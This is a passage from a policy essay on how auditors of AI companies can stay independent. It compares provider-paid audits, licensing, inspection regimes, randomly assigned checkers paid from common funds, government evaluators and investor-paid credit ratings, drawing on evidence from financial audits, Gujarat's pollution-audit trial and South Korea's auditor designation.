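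The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls to be audited.

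### Competing verifiers and lenient ones

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and they write rules more slowly than the models change. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, therefore propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the license of any firm whose clients did badly.

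Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an optional version of the scheme, in which certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. SB 813 originally offered a weaker protection, a presumption of reasonable care. Because Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, a conscientious certifier would want to know how the developer vets them.

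One objection is that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient verifier will have worse outcomes and lose its license. This is plausible where outcomes are frequent and easy to count, such as crashes per million miles for driverless cars. It is much less plausible for a pandemic that a model might help to cause, which would be very rare, or for a fraudulent tax return, which may never be discovered, so q stays low for years in both cases.

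Evidence from other industries mostly supports the objection. American states license private garages to test car emissions, and drivers choose and pay the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues analyzed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. In the formula, competition raised d. The study is observational, but the arrangement is very close to the one California has adopted, in which the state licenses the auditor and the audited party pays.

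Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

A liability shield could make companies more likely to shop for lenient auditors, because a certificate would then be valuable even if nobody believed it, as credit ratings were when regulations required investors to use them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It also cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Employers there can avoid the audit by deciding that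 the law doesn't cover their software, so they don't need to find a lenient auditor.

AI companies currently have few auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety assessments of frontier AI. Two of the best-known groups, METR and Apollo Research, had roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff, respectively. This scarcity gives auditors some bargaining power, but they need access to a company's next model more than they need its fees, and the company may deny access to an auditor that publishes an embarrassing finding.

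### Rules for an auditor whom the provider pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that providers will pay their auditors for now and proposes safeguards against the conflict of interest. Under its proposals, payment must not depend on the findings. Auditors would keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and a public register would list their affiliations and financial stakes. People moving between an audit firm and a provider would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for providers to shop for a favorable auditor.

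Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small field. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, the plan would let recent employees of a provider work on a narrow technical question as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. A cap on revenue from one client is even harder to apply. Other professions commonly set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Even an auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each client, which is above both limits. The plan suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

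The plan also calls for a body like the PCAOB to accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke credentials. This body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. That would raise q directly, but it would also take up scarce experts' time.

The plan says that banning result-based fees is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring future work. It lists alternatives to payment by the AI company, including a common fund and payment by insurers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the plan's many contributors, has argued for using liability insurance to control AI risk. The plan recommends none of these alternatives, but calls for progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

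In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like that of its own staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
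2. The company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can talk to the board without a filter and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for redactions.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding continues even if they report some.
5. Evaluators get the access that highly privileged employees have, apart from exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

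The fourth condition matters most for payment. If funding survives a bad report, d falls close to zero even though the provider supplied the money. The letter includes no mechanism to guarantee this, and a provider could still decline to renew the arrangement a year later for some unrelated reason. Many signatories work for groups that perform such evaluations, so they have an interest in good terms, but the terms mostly restrict the companies' influence over evaluators and do not raise evaluators' fees.

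The table compares these demands with what California enacted. The accord has none of these rules.

| Rule | California's two laws | *Frontier AI Auditing* | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees that depend on the result | Banned for IVOs | Banned | Banned |
| Other business with the provider | No relationship that would impair independence | Strict separation from consulting | No other significant commercial business |
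| Financial ties | No interest that would impair independence | No direct equity for the lead auditor; others disclose theirs | The provider can't own or govern the evaluator |
| Moving to a job with the provider | No job-seeking during the audit | Cooling-off period | No specific rule |
| Dependence on one client | No numerical limit | No "material" dependence, without a number | Funding must survive bad findings |

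### What inspections did for financial audits

The PCAOB is the best test of whether supervision can work while the client still pays. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors review the files on selected audits, concentrating on risky ones, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Under this supervision, the audited company has continued to pay its auditor and to choose it through its audit committee.

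Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors that American inspectors could examine with those they could not. Foreign companies listed in the US often use auditors from their home country, and some governments, including China's, refused to let the inspectors in. Both groups of auditors worked under the same American rules, but those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that auditors in the countries allowing inspection were already better.

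Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) studies investors' reactions instead. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move more when it announces unexpected profits or losses. The inspection regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the study could compare companies already under the regime with those that were not yet. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once the regime applied. This result reflects what investors believed, and they could have been too trusting, but together with Lamoreaux's results it is decent evidence that the audits improved.

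Inspections also drove out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that they were lower quality than those that stayed.

These results are the main reason to take licensed AI auditors seriously. But they are evidence for inspecting auditors, and California has so far enacted only designation, registration and a complaints procedure. An uninspected AI auditor is more like the foreign auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect. Financial inspectors could also check files against long-established accounting and auditing standards, and AI has no standards as settled as those.

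Inspections of auditors have sometimes failed too. White and Iacone (2024) report that Trump Media, the president's social-media company, kept the small firm BF Borgers as its auditor after going public, although PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 100% of the firm's audits that they reviewed. Publishing these findings didn't make clients leave. A month later the SEC accused BF Borgers of faking compliance with audit standards on a huge scale and barred it from the market. The much larger firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because former PCAOB staff had given it confidential lists of which audits the board planned to inspect. An AI provider could prepare in the same way if it knew which of its customers' files an auditor would sample.

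The supervisor also has to withstand political pressure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, which saved the board, but in July the SEC's chair had the board's chair, Erica Williams, step down. Federal AI testing has a similar weakness. Staff at the government's AI safety center, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting several governments appoint and remove the members of an AI audit board so that no single government can capture it, though American lawmakers may dislike the idea.

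### Whether the audits reach individual customers

None of these laws or agreements clearly requires an auditor to examine changes a company makes to its safeguards for particular customers. California's laws cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor would have to examine such changes only if the framework included commitments about them. Illinois's law focuses on catastrophic risk, and the accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.

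If a provider loosened its biology filter for a drug company, the change would involve a risk these audits cover, but an auditor that tested only the standard version of the model would miss it. The manufacturing group's request that its agent stop second-guessing tax work falls outside the listed risks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* includes deliberate misuse in the scope of an audit and tells auditors to verify that the system they tested matches the one in use, including its configuration. A certificate would name the safety configuration it covers and lapse if that configuration changed materially. On a strict reading, a certificate for the standard model doesn't cover a customer given looser safeguards. But nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material, and a provider with hundreds of large customers would argue for a high threshold.

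The embedded evaluators' letter puts safeguard practices within scope, but its exceptions for customers' sensitive data could exclude some of them. A provider might say that the tax agent's settings are confidential to the client. The client's ledger and payroll surely are confidential, but the decision to switch off a safeguard is the provider's own, and an evaluator could review it without seeing any of the client's invoices. California's agency could ask applicants for IVO status about this before 2028, since they all have to submit the methods they propose to use.

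## Checkers assigned and paid from a common fund

Under licensing, a provider can still replace a strict auditor. A more drastic remedy is to stop the checked party from choosing its checker or paying it directly. Most versions apply to the second layer.

The remedy has four parts, and governments have often adopted some without the others. A regulator or a lottery assigns the checker, so the company being checked can't choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. A common fund collects the money and pays the checkers, so no company can withhold a fee or add to it. A fixed fee, set in advance by a third party, keeps checkers from undercutting each other by doing less work. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a random sample of a checker's inspections, make leniency easier to catch.

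Assignment and the common fund lower d in the earlier formula, and back-checks raise q. The fixed fee doesn't correspond to any one term, but without it a checker may not be able to afford an honest inspection.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). The state's High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm.

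The scheme had strong safeguards on paper, but plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board recertified auditors every two years, capped the number of plants each team could audit, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At prices as low as 10,000 rupees, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. A longer account of the same trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), reports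 that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The economists worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants into the new scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new scheme had these rules:

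- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old scheme reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

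Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants in the old scheme. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to pick one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

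Across all pollutants, auditors in the old scheme falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new scheme reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new scheme put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms worked under both schemes at once in the first year and fifteen did in the second, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant that had hired it. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

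Plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the cut was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old scheme. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

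The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the cuts. When the board found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate audits reduced pollution only where the board was likely to act on them.

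### Which part did the work

Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as one package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The trial therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much the assignment, the common fund, the fee, the back-checks and the bonus each contributed.

They argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and go on inventing numbers, or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks. And if auditors were assigned by lottery but paid less than an audit costs, they would still skip the measurements.

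Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how they measured accuracy and made a fresh round of assignments. The visits to plants in the old scheme may also have improved reporting. Auditors whose clients had recently received a visit reported more accurately at other plants in that scheme, presumably because they now expected more visits. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

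Both clues support monitoring and the bonus as the explanation, rather than assignment or the common fund, so Gujarat doesn't prove that changing who picks and pays the checker is enough. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, since firms that worked in both schemes reported differently in each.

### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board approved a version of the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. The board fixes the fee, but plants pay it themselves, according to J-PAL's summary. The approved plan left out the accuracy bonus but called for academics to repeat some audits on site. As of 2019, 3ie reports, the repeat audits had not happened, and officials were reviewing the reports at their desks.

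Gujarat kept the assignment of auditors and the fixed fee, but dropped or postponed the parts with the best evidence of working on their own. A lottery is cheap to run once the software exists, while back-checks cost money every year and annoy the auditors.

India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined the audit reports of 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report, describes data that didn't match the board's inspections or continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports estimated total emissions, as they were supposed to, and five of those contained errors. None of the reports was public. The mismatches don't prove that anyone lied, because emissions vary from day to day. The 26 units also included refineries and power plants, unlike the smaller textile plants in the trial. Still, the findings give little reason to assume that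 the trial's 80% improvement lasted. The board's workload had more than tripled since 2008, and in 2018 the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

Two other states considered Gujarat's model and left their own rules unchanged. India's national audit rules of August 2025 call for auditors to be assigned at random, according to TaxTMI, a tax and legal site. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors for their own compliance work, and that the rules leave the question of payment to later guidelines.

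### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has tried assigning auditors, but with much less of the rest of the package. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one picked by the financial regulator for the next three. Lawmakers introduced this rule after the accounting firm Anjin overlooked a 5.7 trillion won (roughly $5 billion) fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. The regulator also designates auditors for companies that have broken accounting rules or look risky to investors. For fiscal 2026, it notified 1,230 companies of designations in all, 910 of them listed, according to the November issue of Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025), an accounting newsletter.

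The company still pays its designated auditor, and the two negotiate the fee. Fees and audit hours both rose, so some of the extra money paid for more work. But an auditor can also charge more easily when the client can't refuse it, a problem Gujarat prevented by fixing the fee. Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* reports that Korean companies have complained of higher costs without any assurance of better audits.

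The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Yi's *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (2009) studied Korea's older system, which covered only certain companies, and found that designated auditors allowed less manipulation of earnings. An early study of the present system by Mun found no significant effect in 2019 and 2020. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* associates designation with better reporting, judged mainly by how much companies smooth their earnings from year to year. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* found that audit quality dropped once the designated period ended and companies could choose their own auditors again.

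*주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, which covers listed companies from 2017 to 2022, points to a reason for the disagreement. On average, audit quality fell under designation, but it improved where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. A designated auditor is usually new to the company and needs time to learn its business. The benefit of designation may outweigh this drawback only where it breaks up a long, comfortable relationship. This also makes the Korean results hard to separate from the effects of mandatory firm rotation.

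These studies infer audit quality from patterns in companies' accounts, so they could miss small effects, whereas the Gujarat researchers could measure the pollution itself. Korean auditors also probably had less room for improvement than auditors who had been selling invented readings for $200. Still, the difference in results is large enough to suggest that assignment achieves much less by itself than when combined with the other Gujarat reforms.

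The government has gradually made concessions. It announced a review after more than half of listed companies had designated auditors, but the reform stalled. The Korean Accounting Association then argued for letting companies choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six, having found no difference in audit quality between the two (Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*). In December 2024 regulators announced that companies with good audit governance could put off designation by three years. The October issue of Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025) names the first three beneficiaries: the tobacco company KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities. The scheme is still in force, since about 2,700 companies had to file designation data by mid-September 2026 (Edaily's *금감원, 감사인 지정자료 제출 안내…2700여곳 대상* (2026)).

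### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning credit-rating agencies. In May 2010, while debating the financial reforms that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat. It covered structured finance, the bundles of mortgages and other loans whose risk the agencies had badly misjudged.

A bank that wanted a first rating for such a product would have had to apply to a new board, supervised by the SEC and with investors in the majority. The board would have picked the agency, by lottery or another method. It would have reviewed each agency's accuracy every year and could have given more work to the more accurate ones. The bank would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more ratings elsewhere, but an agency could no longer have won the first one by promising a good result. This differs from the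 investor-pays model, which changes who pays.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with a two-year study. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study if it judged one necessary or appropriate, and to use Franken's design unless it found a better one. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, published in December 2012, recommended a public roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never created the board.

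The rating agencies had lobbied against the plan, but some of the objections were reasonable. An agency with guaranteed work might have had less reason to improve its methods. Investors might have read the board's choice as a government endorsement, when another part of Dodd-Frank was meant to reduce official reliance on ratings. Accuracy was also hard to reward, because a mortgage security can take years to default. The law didn't force the SEC to resolve these problems, and by 2013 the anger that had gotten the amendment through the Senate had faded.

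The four designs differ a good deal once broken into parts:

| Scheme | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who sets the fee | Who reviews the checker's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial, 2009–2010 | A lottery | A central pool | The researchers | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A lottery run by software | The plant | The pollution board | Officials at their desks, as of 2019 |
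| South Korea since 2019 | The regulator, usually for three years in nine | The company | The company and the auditor | The regulator, through its ordinary reviews |
| Franken amendment (never in force) | A board with an investor majority | The bank | The agency, unless the board stepped in | The board, once a year |

Only the trial had a real common fund.

### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

The nearest AI equivalent of Franken's board is the federal clearinghouse proposed in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo published on September 28, 2026. The clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, finance them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The memo argues that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government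 institutes also test models, though they too often need the company's consent.

The fees would be voluntary, unlike the audits in Gujarat and South Korea. A provider that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably leave, and one with something to hide might never join. Even in Gujarat, where the law let the state close plants that failed to file, around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants in the old scheme were among them.

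An optional scheme would still weaken the incentive to be lenient. In the earlier example, an auditor expected $10 million in future fees from one client. If five auditors share that work by lottery, each expects $2 million. If a strict report adds a 10% chance that the client leaves the scheme, it costs the auditor $0.2 million on average, well below the $1 million expected penalty for leniency. But the clearinghouse could lose its fees on the whole $10 million. It would therefore have more reason than any single auditor to keep the client happy, and could do so by accrediting fewer strict auditors. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem because the client cannot leave.

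Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund outside government. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the article puts at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, provide the initial money. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

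The size of the levy depends heavily on what counts as capital spending. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing through purchase commitments and leases, which a narrow definition could miss. The plan also leaves contributions voluntary at first, so the largest contributors could threaten the whole fund, even though no company could punish an individual assessor by withholding money.

An industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) would be harder to leave than a voluntary scheme. FINRA is the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and their fees pay for the staff who write its rules, examine firms and impose fines. The SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. A similar body for AI could require every large provider to join and could assign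 its own staff to examine them, so no provider would choose its checker or negotiate a separate fee.

FINRA's record shows that examiners can miss a fraud even without pressure over fees if they are unsure of their authority. In 2009 a committee of its board reviewed how it had missed Allen Stanford's sale of about $7 billion in bogus certificates of deposit. At least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings between 2003 and 2005, but its staff doubted that the certificates fell within its authority. An AI body with authority over models but not over customer contracts could miss a loosened safeguard for a similar reason.

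### When the money still comes from industry

All three AI proposals rely on money from the companies being examined. This is less troubling if payment is compulsory and no company can reduce its share by complaining, because the levy is then closer to a tax than to a fee for service.

Companies that fund a checker together can still influence the terms of its work. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviewing their drugs, and in return the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the study's data. If the finding is right, the industry weakened the checks through these deadlines, without paying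 for the approval of any particular drug.

AI companies, which release models every few weeks, would similarly press for quick audits as a condition of paying. A fund would find it hard to refuse them if its budget were renegotiated every few years. Setting their contributions by a legal formula, such as a percentage of spending on computing, would give them fewer chances to bargain.

The supply of assessors may limit the fund more than money does. If six companies each paid $10 million to $50 million a year, and an assessor cost $500,000 a year including computing, the fund could employ 120 to 600 people, but only a few hundred people now do this work full-time.

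Random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified checkers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the trial's first year, each visit took about a day, and any certified team could test a boiler. If only three organizations can test a frontier model for biological risks, a provider can guess which one will be assigned and will soon deal with the same people again. South Korea had a milder shortage. Few firms could audit a company as large as Samsung Electronics, so in the first round of designations the regulator replaced its auditor of about 40 years with Anjin, the firm that had missed the Daewoo fraud.

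Assignments lasting several years would spare scarce auditors from repeatedly learning a new provider's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for the same reason when an auditor must first learn a client's books. The fund could also spend some of its money on training new auditors. Until there are more auditors, assignment will probably do more to stop providers from dismissing them than to stop them from becoming too familiar with providers.

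### Government evaluators

A government can avoid relying on company fees altogether by employing the evaluators itself. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test frontier models at public expense, so they lose no revenue when they issue an unfavorable report. But where access is voluntary, a company can influence an institute by threatening to withhold its next model.

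The SAFE AI Act would strengthen the evaluators' position by placing them inside AI companies. There they could see things that never reach an audit report, such as an account manager asking the safety team in a meeting to relax a filter. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

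American banking has long used resident examiners, with uneven results. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and concluded that its examiners had been too deferential to the institutions they supervised. This happened without any bank paying an examiner, because people who share a building with the staff they examine, and need their cooperation every day, tend to adopt some of their views.

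More frequent checks may also achieve little if they don't lead to penalties. In a separate part of the Gujarat study, recently retired board staff roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. Preliminary results showed more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. An AI evaluator who can only report problems to a department in Washington would face the same difficulty.

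Politics can also distort verdicts without any payment from the company. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues' *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The study links part of the states' leniency to concern for the local economy. A national government that considers its AI companies essential to growth or to competing with China has a similar reason to be lenient with them.

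The Federation of American Scientists' memo argues that Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to remove agency commissioners, have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. It therefore prefers private auditors under federal supervision to an agency that does the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would accredit and assign those auditors, so an administration that controlled it could exclude the ones it disliked. A published lottery, like the one Gujarat's software runs, would make that harder, as would accreditation terms that outlast an administration.

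The government is also a customer whose use the provider has to vet, which creates a further conflict. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over Anthropic's limits on military use. Suppose a provider loosens a safeguard for a defense agency and a Commerce Department evaluator concludes that the change is dangerous. The evaluator would be criticizing something another part of the government had requested, possibly for work too secret to discuss in public. A government angry at a provider for refusing military work could also assign it an unusually hostile evaluator.

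In these cases, a fund outside government has an advantage if its assessors have the necessary security clearances. Government evaluators should at least report to someone with no role in buying AI, and publish how many customer-specific safeguard changes they examined for government clients. For commercial customers such as the manufacturing group, the government's conflict of interest is much smaller, and public money is probably the more independent source of funding.

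### Back-checking a verdict about a customer

Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollution at the same outlet. Some of an AI auditor's findings would be almost as easy to check again. A second assessor could take a random fifth of the customer accounts the first had examined and look for safeguards that the provider had switched off. The fund could then pay more to auditors whose findings the second assessor confirmed, as in the second year of the Gujarat trial.

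The €40 million invoice is a harder case, because two honest reviewers might disagree about whether it was fraudulent. If the second reviewer overturns the first, this may show only that the case was close. A pattern would be more informative, such as one auditor's doubtful calls nearly always favoring customers that spend more than $10 million a year.

Planted cases would give the fund a known right answer to check auditors against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by the economist David Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor randomly changes what the monitor observes and sees whether the monitor reports the change. Pollution boards can't easily do this with a river, but an AI fund could do it fairly cheaply by arranging for a few customers to send requests that clearly break the provider's policy. It would then check whether the auditor finds those accounts and reports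 how the provider handled them. If the group included both small and very large customers, the exercise would also test whether the provider had treated the large ones more leniently.

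## Checks paid for by users or insurers

Whoever would lose from a wrong verdict can also pay the checker, so that the party being checked has no fee to withhold. An investor who relies on a credit rating can pay for it, and an insurer that must cover the damage from an AI model can pay someone to examine the model first.

Credit ratings are the best test of this remedy because the industry has used both payment models. Investors paid for ratings for most of the twentieth century, and in the 1970s the big agencies began charging the companies they rated.

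### Ratings before and after the switch

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

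In a summary of their paper, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, which saved issuers roughly 10 basis points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the new fees were the cause. The higher ratings may have been accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. But this is the cleanest evidence available, because it follows one agency under both payment models, while later studies compare different agencies, which may also differ in skill and method.

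*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency whose subscribers pay for its ratings. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the study controlled for Moody's policy of avoiding frequent rating changes. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

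An investor-paid agency may also improve its rivals' ratings. Egan-Jones, another small American agency, charged investors and began covering different companies at different times. Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it, and found that they became more responsive to changes in credit risk. The market also reacted more when S&P changed a rating, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study, published under the same title (2014).

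Competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, instead made the older agencies' ratings worse. So a new competitor's effect on ratings may depend on whether investors or issuers pay it. An agency that doesn't rely on issuer fees makes other agencies' inflated ratings easier to spot, which raises q in the earlier formula. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked ones that already worried investors, in which case S&P might have watched them more closely anyway.

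Companies also seem to have responded to the extra scrutiny. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

More recent evidence is less favorable to investor-paid ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but reversed them more often too. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that investor-paid agencies' advantage in timeliness over issuer-paid ones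 shrank after American reforms of 2002 to 2006.

These results are compatible. Charging issuers probably made S&P's ratings more generous, but S&P could still outperform a smaller agency with fewer analysts. Similarly, an AI checker funded by users could do worse than a well-staffed auditor paid by the provider.

### Readers who don't pay

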